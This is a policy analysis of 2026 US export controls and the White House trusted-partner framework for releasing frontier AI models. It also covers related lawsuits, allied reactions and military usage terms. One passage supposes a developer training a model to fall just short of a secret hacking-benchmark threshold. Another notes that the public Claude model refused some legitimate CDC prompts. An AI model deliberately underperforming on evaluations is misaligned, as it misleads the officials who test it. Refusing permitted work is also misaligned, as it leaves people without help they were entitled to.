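The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets the bureau require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for applying the provision to every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The best defence of so broad a rule is probably that a Chinese agency could open an account through a front company in Singapore or Dubai. But the letter required no licence to serve American companies at home, so the agency could also use a front company in Delaware.

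Both provisions apply only to exports. Anthropic offered both models only through hosted access, so a user in Paris who sent a prompt received an answer, not a copy of the model. To apply the provisions, Commerce therefore had to treat using a model as exporting it.

For foreigners inside the United States, the letter relied on the concept of a deemed export. If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule makes sense for blueprints, since an engineer who has studied one can carry the knowledge home.

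The deemed export rule is a poor fit for a hosted model, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues. A deemed export requires a "release", and the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access to technology is not a release. People who use Fable 5 never see its weights, architecture or source code. Some Anthropic engineers work directly with the weights, and a licence requirement for the foreigners among them would have been much easier to defend.

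The bureau had treated other online software the same way for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised that giving a customer remote access to cloud software is not an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. Companies planned around those opinions, and all three were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Members of Congress seem to have read the law the same way, because a bill the House passed in January, the Remote Access Security Act, would be unnecessary if Commerce already had power over foreign remote access to controlled technology.

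Commerce could answer with an argument about distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough answers amount to a copy, then access might amount to a release. But in a similar case, the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to something like their source code. Because distillation takes so many queries, it is a good reason to limit mass querying or investigate suspicious accounts, but a weak reason to stop a Canadian law firm from using the model at all.

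Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests a different theory, that the controlled technology is the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some equipment and software for cyberattacks is on the control list. Working attack code might well qualify, and a user clearly receives it. But this theory covers only dangerous answers, and Commerce required a licence for the whole model. To justify that under this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was what the two sides disagreed about. Rozenshtein nonetheless considers the legal framework plausible on its face.

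Mayer Brown points to 0Y521, a category in the control list that the bureau keeps for newly identified technologies. Commerce could have taken the more orderly route of publishing a technical threshold there, which every developer could have checked its own models against. This would have taken longer than a letter, and it would also have covered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 if that model crossed the threshold. The government reportedly had no plans to place export controls on other companies' models of similar ability.

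### The exemption in Annex A

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had been negotiating with him. It allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an attachment, Annex A, as well as to those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Commerce kept the controls on Fable 5, which stayed offline even though it was the version with cybersecurity safeguards, which Mythos 5 lacked. The decision makes some sense because Mythos 5 was going to a short list of known organisations, while Fable 5 was going to anyone with an account.

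Applied to Mythos 5, the two letters had these effects:

| Who wants to use Mythos 5 | After 12 June | After 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| American employee of a US bank on Annex A | No licence needed, but Anthropic had shut the model off | Allowed |
| Indian employee of the same bank | Licence needed | Allowed |
| American employee of a US utility not on Annex A | No licence needed, but Anthropic had shut the model off | No licence needed, but Anthropic supplied only approved organisations |
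| French researcher at Anthropic | Licence needed | Allowed |
| Security team of a German bank | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The exemption in effect made access depend on where people worked rather than on their nationality. Its operative sentence made no exception for employees from China or Russia, so a Chinese citizen at a listed American bank could use the model while the head of security at a German bank could not. The second letter was better designed to manage risk than the first, because a large employer vets its staff, controls their computers and can dismiss them, and Anthropic could not do any of that with a stranger who had a login.

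Commerce did not publish Annex A. More than 100 organisations were on it, including many Fortune 500 companies, according to a source in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic called them "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" in a statement quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). About 200 organisations had been using Mythos earlier in the month, so roughly half were probably still waiting.

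It is even less clear how officials chose the entries. The letter referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that a model passes from an approved user to a forbidden one, and said that appropriate safeguards were in place. It did not explain why officials approved one company and not another. Annex A was about as long as the list of 111 organisations that the administration had approved some weeks before, so officials may have started from that list and crossed out the foreign names, though this is only a guess based on the similar lengths. An American water company missing from Annex A could not find out whether Commerce had rejected it or never considered it.

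### Withdrawal, and a lawsuit without a ruling

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), he attributed the decision to the bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day.

*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce withdrew the licence requirement in reliance on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to agree release procedures with the government for current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also announced that it would give designated officials early access to its most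 capable models and their safeguards, assign engineers to help with the testing, and set aside computing power for government research.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic had done with the government for almost two years. The rest went further than any US statute required, and Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed ten days before the June letter, described such cooperation as voluntary. But the government could switch off Anthropic's best product if the company broke its promises. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that the threat of another shutdown could endanger the sale. Anthropic had good reasons to cooperate even without this threat, but the threat left it in a weaker bargaining position than the government.

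A court might have decided whether the June order was lawful, but a full review was unlikely because section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Companies usually rely on that act to ask a judge to strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary, badly reasoned or unsupported by evidence. They can still challenge an export control by arguing that the agency violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers.

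The second argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company asked the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend an export restriction that Commerce had placed on it. The court refused, holding that challengers must show that the agency violated a clear and specific command in the statute. A judge could therefore think Commerce made an ordinary mistake in reading "export" and still leave the order in place.

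Legion LegalTech, a company that builds software for lawsuits, sued anyway on 23 June. Its platform relied on Fable 5, and it had employees in Canada. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and framed its case to fit the narrow grounds for challenge that the statute leaves. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued in its complaint that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, and that a model and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from controls under a separate law on economic sanctions.

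The court never ruled, because Legion dropped the case after its access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Commerce had already withdrawn the order by then, which left Legion little to ask a judge for. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, complained that an agency had been able to shut off commercial AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Commerce can use the same legal theory for another order and withdraw that order too before a judge tests the theory.

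### A South Korean company and a suspicion about China

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, was the foreign partner that worried US officials, according to a Wired report cited by Tom's Hardware. It had joined Project Glasswing in the June expansion. Soon afterwards, the White House asked Anthropic to remove the company because of alleged ties to China, and Anthropic did so immediately.

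SK Telecom denies having any ties to China. Its current business there is tiny, with seven employees and about $1.9 million in revenue in 2024. But in 2004 it formed a joint venture with China Unicom, a state-owned operator, and it later held about 6.6% of China Unicom, which it sold in 2009. It still has a stake worth about $17 million in the joint venture. The security concern reportedly centred on its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large interests in Chinese chips and energy.

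If the parent company was the problem, it's hard to see why the reported request covered only SK Telecom. SK hynix, a memory chip maker in the same group, received Mythos in the same expansion. Spies may find a phone company a more attractive target because its network carries other people's messages, but the White House has not offered that explanation. SK Telecom had no published standard to measure itself against. On 17 June, while both new models were offline, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and signed an agreement with South Korea's science ministry that named SK Telecom as a local partner.

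It is also unclear how much concern over SK Telecom contributed to the order of 12 June. The White House officials who spoke to the Washington Post described a loss of trust that began with the partner list and ended with Amazon's report. A person close to Anthropic treated the two as separate issues, according to Askhoma's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy*, a copy of Wired's article. Removing SK Telecom had already dealt with the immediate concern, so that concern alone can't explain an order against every foreigner, though it may explain why officials were unwilling to give Anthropic more time.

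### Allied governments

South Korea's government learned about the order when its own agencies and companies lost their access, shortly after they joined Project Glasswing. *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* (Hong, 2026) describes the scramble in Seoul. The European Commission warned that such controls "should not be discriminatory", and European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

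CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, argued that an order aimed at cyberattackers had hurt the people who defend against them. Early access gives defenders a head start, but the newest foreign partners had it for only days before Commerce interrupted it, just as they were starting to use the model.

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thinks that Europeans misread the episode. In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), he describes the order as either a reasonable or a disproportionate response to a security problem, but not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The record supports him on intent. The order treated Britain and Brazil alike, Americans lost access too, and the order ended in less than three weeks. For a hospital or ministry that depends on the model, though, intent matters less than a foreign government's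 ability to cut off its access in an evening.

Foreign customers can respond by buying elsewhere. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers, even inferior ones, and encourage other countries to develop alternatives. American companies made a similar complaint about encryption controls in the 1990s. Eighteen days is too short to see whether anyone switched for good, but alternatives already exist, including Chinese open-weight models that no American order can turn off.

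The withdrawal of 30 June ended Commerce's licence requirement for every foreign user, but it did not immediately restore access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign partners. Even without that requirement, Anthropic said in the same announcement that it was still coordinating with the US government to extend access to its other domestic and international partners. Government involvement later became a regular part of the highest tier of the Cyber Verification Program.

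Anthropic keeps most members' names secret, so it is difficult to tell which foreign governments and banks had Mythos by December. The British government has had access for testing through its AI Security Institute, which examined Mythos Preview and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Press reports in June also named ENISA, NATO and a handful of South Korean organisations as recipients, though SK Telecom then lost its place. None of these is a bank, and the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners was American. Foreign banks and ministries can use the public Fable models with the cybersecurity safeguards in place.

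### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried a more systematic way of sorting foreigners. Its AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three groups, mainly to control advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, could import the chips with few limits. Most other countries faced a cap on how many they could buy, and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, would get essentially none. The rule split the European Union, with France and the Netherlands in the first group and Poland and Greece in the second.

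The rule also created the first export control on the weights of AI models. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, but not models whose weights were public. A developer could generally send controlled weights to companies based in the 18 allied countries without a licence. It needed a licence to send them anywhere else, and Commerce would normally refuse.

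Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. It argued that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. Lawyers describe the rule's current status differently. Harvard Law Review treats it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Reddie likewise says the bureau does not currently enforce the entry for model weights, 4E091. The weights control thus seems to remain in the regulations, and a later administration could revive it.

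The abandoned rule would have been much gentler on allies than the order of June 2026. It controlled who could possess a model's weights but did not restrict the use of hosted models. Under that rule, a German bank could have received a copy of a closed American model without a licence, if any developer had been willing to supply one. Under the June order, the same bank could not lawfully use Fable 5, even as a hosted model. The rule's country lists were also public, so governments that disliked their placement could see the reason for it and lobby to change it, as several did.

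Country groups can miss risks specific to one organisation, as the SK Telecom case shows. South Korea was in the most trusted group, and both SK Telecom and its parent have their headquarters there, so the Diffusion Rule would have let the company through. A suspicion about the company's business connections alarmed the White House. To catch that kind of risk, a government has to look at organisations individually, as the US government did in June, and an organisation can answer the suspicion only if somebody tells it what the suspicion is.

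## The US trusted-partner framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce used export law against Anthropic. The order was meant to settle similar questions by agreement. It asks developers to show the government their most capable models early and to work with officials to choose the first outside users, which it calls trusted partners. Officials spent the summer clearing these partners under rules that few people outside the government and the leading AI companies have read.

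### What the order provides

Only section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) deals with the release of models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, so its staff should be able to recognise a dangerous ability. The agency also has its own uses for the models it judges. In August its deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part in the testing (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access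 to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

A developer can ask officials whether a model it is still building will qualify. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The selection is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order gives no criteria for it.

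Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, though press accounts often describe them as a delay before public release. The order does not limit how long partners may then have exclusive access to the model.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit does not extend to Commerce's power over exports, which comes from a statute, and section 5 leaves agencies' statutory powers intact. The June export order therefore did not breach section 3(c), although the two are hard to reconcile. Section 5 also rules out any right enforceable against the government in court. Most executive orders contain such a sentence, but in this one it leaves a rejected organisation with no basis for appeal.

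| Step | Who decides | What the developer can learn | What a would-be partner can learn or contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA, after consulting others | Assessments, "as appropriate" | Nothing, because the process is secret |
| Designating a model | Director of the NSA | Whether its own model qualifies | Nothing, unless someone announces it |
| Government access for up to 30 days | The developer, by agreeing to it | The terms on confidentiality, security and use | Nothing |
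| Choosing trusted partners | Developer and government together | Which partners officials accept | No criteria, application form, reasons or appeal |
| Releasing the model to the public | The developer, on paper | Whether officials object | The release date, once the developer gives one |

The order deals with small defenders separately, in Section 2. It directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A rural hospital therefore has a stronger claim to access under the order's text than under Anthropic's criteria, which favoured organisations that write widely used software. But the order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it is unclear how CISA would pay for the expanded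 tools, or how the Treasury would pay for the new clearinghouse the order also requires.

The same briefing for Congress lists ways the review could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or a month could be too short to find the problem. Collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would also give spies a reason to attack those systems.

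### The GPT-5.6 preview

Officials were approving partners before they had finished the framework. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on 24 June that GPT-5.6 would go to a small group first at the government's request. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, made the request together with the president's Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman wrote in a memo quoted by Quartz (2026) that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

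The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies. It covered all three versions of the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sol was the most powerful, while OpenAI described Terra as competitive with its older GPT-5.5 at half the price and Luna as its lowest-cost option. Officials who feared new hacking abilities had a reason to hold back Sol, but a much weaker one to hold back a cheaper model about as good as its predecessor. Since the threshold was secret and perhaps not yet set, no outsider could check whether Terra and Luna were covered frontier models.

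In an announcement quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI objected that the process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It complied anyway because it saw the process as the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

That judgement proved right. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the passage. The order's deadline for the classified benchmark was still more than three weeks away. Officials may already have had a working version, or may have cleared the model on some other basis.

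### Gold Eagle and the cleared customers

The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Without one, five companies with the same model may scan the same program and send its maintainers five reports of the same bug. The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) traces it to section 2(d) of the order, which covers scanning, confirming flaws and distributing patches. The White House announcement (2026) covers only those tasks and does not mention choosing who may use a model.

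Three days later, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models, citing a person familiar with the matter. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve releases, and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

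Better evidence came out in October, when a lawsuit required the Office of the National Cyber Director to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that 28 of the 30 were messages to AI laboratories identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. All but one were emails; the other was a letter from the Commerce Department. The first was sent on 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, and the last on 17 September, an average of one message every three days. The last date may only reflect when officials stopped searching for records.

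CNBC's sources were therefore right that officials clear customers, and the White House's denial can be true only of the decision to release a model at all. The sources may have been wrong about Gold Eagle's role. The government said it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and none of the records it listed set out terms for joining Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse could have taken over clearing customers later, but in the summer the Office of the National Cyber Director seems to have done it by email.

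The mention of customer lists also suggests that a developer proposes an organisation as a trusted partner, presumably because it is already a customer or wants to be one, and officials accept or reject the name. If so, a water company that has never bought anything from OpenAI or Anthropic would have no developer to propose it.

### A framework for participants only

On 3 August an official said the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went through it with officials at the White House, according to 高 (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the White House planned to give the details only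 to companies in the process, and that those not invited to the meeting learned nothing. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House also withheld the testing metrics and the date companies would start using the framework.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop*, which cites people briefed on the meetings. By their account, a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment where only certain employees can access it and their access is logged in detail. These are probably government employees, because the order lists insider risk among the conditions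 of government access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their public form rather than early versions, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

Under a definition based on the state of the art, a model can drop out of the category when a competitor releases a better one, even though it can still do as much damage as before. That may be acceptable if defenders have patched their systems in the meantime. Companies with less advanced models will probably stay outside the framework, so they will avoid the review but won't get an official assessment of whether their models are dangerous.

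By September, companies wanted to become trusted partners but did not know how, although officials had been clearing partners for more than two months. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described the status as perhaps one of the most sought-after in corporate America and said nobody outside the administration could explain the programme. The organisations that got in had presumably been able to ask a developer or an official how to join.

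Foreign governments faced the same uncertainty with more at stake. Axios could not establish in August whether any of them would qualify as trusted partners. British officials, whose AI Security Institute had tested several leading American models, at some point lost permission to test advanced US models. In October the White House reversed that decision, according to press reports summarised by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Other allies could infer little from the reversal about their own chances. Two days later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed sharing with foreign governments among the points that the unpublished framework left unclear.

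### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework reportedly does not cover any model whose developer publishes its weights. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three people familiar with the policy. According to Axios, the framework also explicitly states that it places no restrictions on open models after their release.

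The executive order contains no such exemption. It tells officials to set the threshold by a model's cyber abilities, regardless of who holds the weights. An American open-weight model could therefore be good enough at hacking to reach the NSA's threshold and still escape review because anyone will be able to download it.

This understates the relative risk of open models. Nobody can recall published weights the way Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in one evening in June, which is a reason to examine an open model more carefully before release.

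Nobody can control an open model once it is published, but the framework's review happens before then, while the model is still on its developer's computers, just as a closed one would be. The usual reason for exempting open models, that they can't be controlled, therefore doesn't apply here either. A developer could even give trusted partners a head start by sharing the model with them a month before publishing it.

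Competition with China is a more serious reason to exempt open models, but it applies just as well to closed ones. Chinese developers will not send their models to the NSA, so a review would slow down only the American ones. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July, CNBC reported that it had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks called this concerning and warned that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States got bogged down in them. If a Chinese company can offer everyone something close to GPT-5.6, however, holding back GPT-5.6 achieves little too. Competition is therefore an argument against the whole framework rather than for exempting only open models.

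Officials may also have thought that open models were too weak to worry about. Dahlkamp and colleagues wrote that open models did not yet match the top American models, which is hard to reconcile with CNBC's description of Kimi K3 three weeks earlier. If open models are weaker, though, they will fall below the threshold and need no exemption. The exemption matters only for an open model that reaches the threshold, which is the model officials would most want to see in advance.

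Open models benefit defenders. A foreign hospital can use one without Washington's permission, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that open models strengthen cybersecurity. A review would delay those benefits by at most 30 days. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, since people who run their own models need chips. Its staff took part in the August meetings, and Huang had met Lutnick and Trump the week before. Nvidia therefore had a good opportunity to ask for the exemption, though the timing does not prove that the company was responsible for it.

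So far the exemption has probably done little harm, because the strongest American models are closed. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to give away their main products to avoid a month's wait. Nvidia and Meta, which campaign for open models, have more reason to use it. The exemption's first real test will come when an American company trains an open model that reaches the threshold.

### The lawsuit over the records

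On 7 August Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn statement by one of the nonprofit's lawyers, describes the responses. The Office of the National Cyber Director said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Office of Science and Technology Policy would not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked for the text to be pasted into an email. Commerce's export bureau and the Treasury did not acknowledge the request.

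Protect Democracy sued all four in federal court in Washington on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) explains the organisation's complaint that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, and which customers can have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The two sides reached an agreement that month, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration nevertheless declined to produce the documents on 30 October. The administration had found 30 records and withheld all 60 pages.

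The government's list of records describes the framework as seven pages long and dated 31 July. The first of 28 messages clearing partners went out five weeks earlier, before the rules for choosing them were finished. The only record the government listed on the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle was a 24 May draft of the executive order. The list included no separate legal analysis of the finished framework.

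The government cited national security, confidential business information, privileged internal advice, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about threats, as grounds for secrecy. The national security claim is surprising for the framework itself, because US freedom-of-information law allows it only for properly classified records. El-Mallawany's statement refers to August reports in which the White House acknowledged that the framework was not classified. Someone may have classified it later, or the reports may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the four grounds by 6 November.

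Secrecy is easier to defend for the benchmark. A realistic test of hacking may contain unpatched flaws or methods that the NSA uses, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fall just short of the threshold. Foreign governments could also learn which abilities Washington fears most. Even so, Jake Taylor, the founding director of the Commerce centre that reportedly runs the government's pre-release evaluations, has argued for public, standardised testing tools. According to El-Mallawany, Taylor thinks the value of trusted, independent standards outweighs any risk from disclosure.

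The reasons for hiding the test don't apply to the procedure, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing how a water company applies, how long a review takes or which official signs the decision. The case for hiding partners' names is stronger than for the procedure but weaker than for the test, since a company may not want criminals to know which models protect it, or that it has access worth stealing. The administration has kept the test, the procedure and the names secret.

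### Whether participation is voluntary

Critics on both left and right call the result a licensing system in all but name. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to such a system, though no single step created it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, made the same charge on 26 June, the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy", in which the administration intervenes company by company without setting out its rules. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what standards it used.

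A licensing system needs a requirement to get permission and a penalty for acting without it. Something very like the requirement exists for early customers. Altman's memo described approval customer by customer, and the government's own list of records shows that it kept clearing partners for months.

The order contains no penalty, and Just Security pointed out that it cites no statute that could support a mandatory permit, so the courts would quickly block one. The Center for American Progress says the penalty comes from export law. Two weeks before OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6, the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's best models offline. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the White House was running a "soft compliance" system. Ji thinks a company has no choice but to comply once officials decide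 that its model threatens national security.

The administration answers that every test and meeting is voluntary. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued on 1 October for closer collaboration with industry and against overregulation (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). The administration's answer has some support, since Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give government testers early access to their models well before the June order. OpenAI also described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had reasons to stay on good terms with the White House, but it was not simply flattering the administration, since Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news".

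The critics are mostly right about the choice of early customers. If officials strike a company from a developer's list, that company can't use the model, even if the developer volunteered the list. The charge is weaker for public release. GPT-5.6 was delayed by twelve days, and the Center for American Progress names no model that officials have blocked outright under the framework. It even concedes that the June action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It would settle the matter if a developer turned down a request, released its model anyway and suffered nothing for it, but no developer is known to have tried.

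The informality also removes a check that a licence would provide. An agency that refuses a licence normally must cite a statute and give a reason, and a judge can review both, although Congress has weakened that protection for export controls. In June, OpenAI received only a request, so it had no order to challenge. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that clears the Republican National Committee for a new model before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but the excluded party might never find out while the list of partners stays secret.

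The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order has a benefit. Section 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing, but the rest of the section creates what a workable licensing law would need, a government test that can show when a model has become dangerous. The test will be the hardest part of such a law to build, and it may already exist if Congress ever passes one.

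### The September accord

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". The accord is voluntary and "morally binding", meaning that no court or agency will enforce it.

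The accord adds a promise, missing from the framework, that outsiders will check how developers control their own models. Meta and Nvidia, whose open models the framework does not cover, also signed the accord, but their signatures do not establish whether an audit would cover a model before its weights are released. As reported, the accord does not help organisations become trusted partners, because its main points concern how developers behave rather than whom they or the government admit as partners.

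## Exemptions for armed forces and intelligence agencies

A state can escape a developer's restrictions in three ways. The developer can loosen its usage policy for government customers, a contract can permit any lawful use, or a president can order agencies to obtain the strongest models. The US government has used all three. Its demand for a contract permitting any lawful use led to litigation with Anthropic in March 2026, three months before the two sides clashed over export licences.

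### Looser terms for government customers

A usage policy lists what customers may not use a model for. In June 2024 Anthropic wrote exceptions to its policy that let selected US agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on weapons design, censorship and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 its terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Throughout, Anthropic kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human deciding that it should.

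Since March 2025 the Department has also used a different model, Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for national security work. The public version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect a harmful request. Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores each prompt for risk and cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores. It therefore has no technical way to enforce its two prohibitions and cannot directly see how the military uses the model. Anthropic usually has closer control over a security firm in its Cyber Verification Program.

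Some government work needs looser safeguards. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can resemble questions about biological weapons. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the agency's access.

OpenAI changed its rules for everyone instead of granting exemptions. Its public usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when OpenAI deleted those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons.

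### Contracts for any lawful use

On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause removes the developer's own prohibitions, leaving the law as the only limit on use. The legal limits on surveillance come mostly from the Constitution, Congress and the courts. For autonomous weapons, the main American rule is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban such weapons. Hegseth can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, so the clause comes close to letting the Pentagon set its own limits on autonomous weapons.

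OpenAI agreed to terms for classified work at the end of February, within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. The contract allowed use for all lawful purposes, but it also cited existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said that the versions of those rules in force at signing would keep applying to its models, even if the government later changed them. After public criticism, it added wording in March against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

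In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. They included SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the startup Reflection AI. PYMNTS's *Pentagon Taps Seven AI Firms for Classified Networks* (2026) reported that approval now took less than three months, down from 18 or more. Under Hegseth's memo, each contract must include the clause.

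The Pentagon wanted several suppliers so that it would not depend on any one. Faster approval helps it add suppliers but leaves less time to examine a little-known company. One of Reflection AI's backers is 1789 Capital, an investment firm in which the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. That connection is a reason to put the grounds for approval on record, though it doesn't show favouritism.

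### How the Anthropic dispute reached two courts

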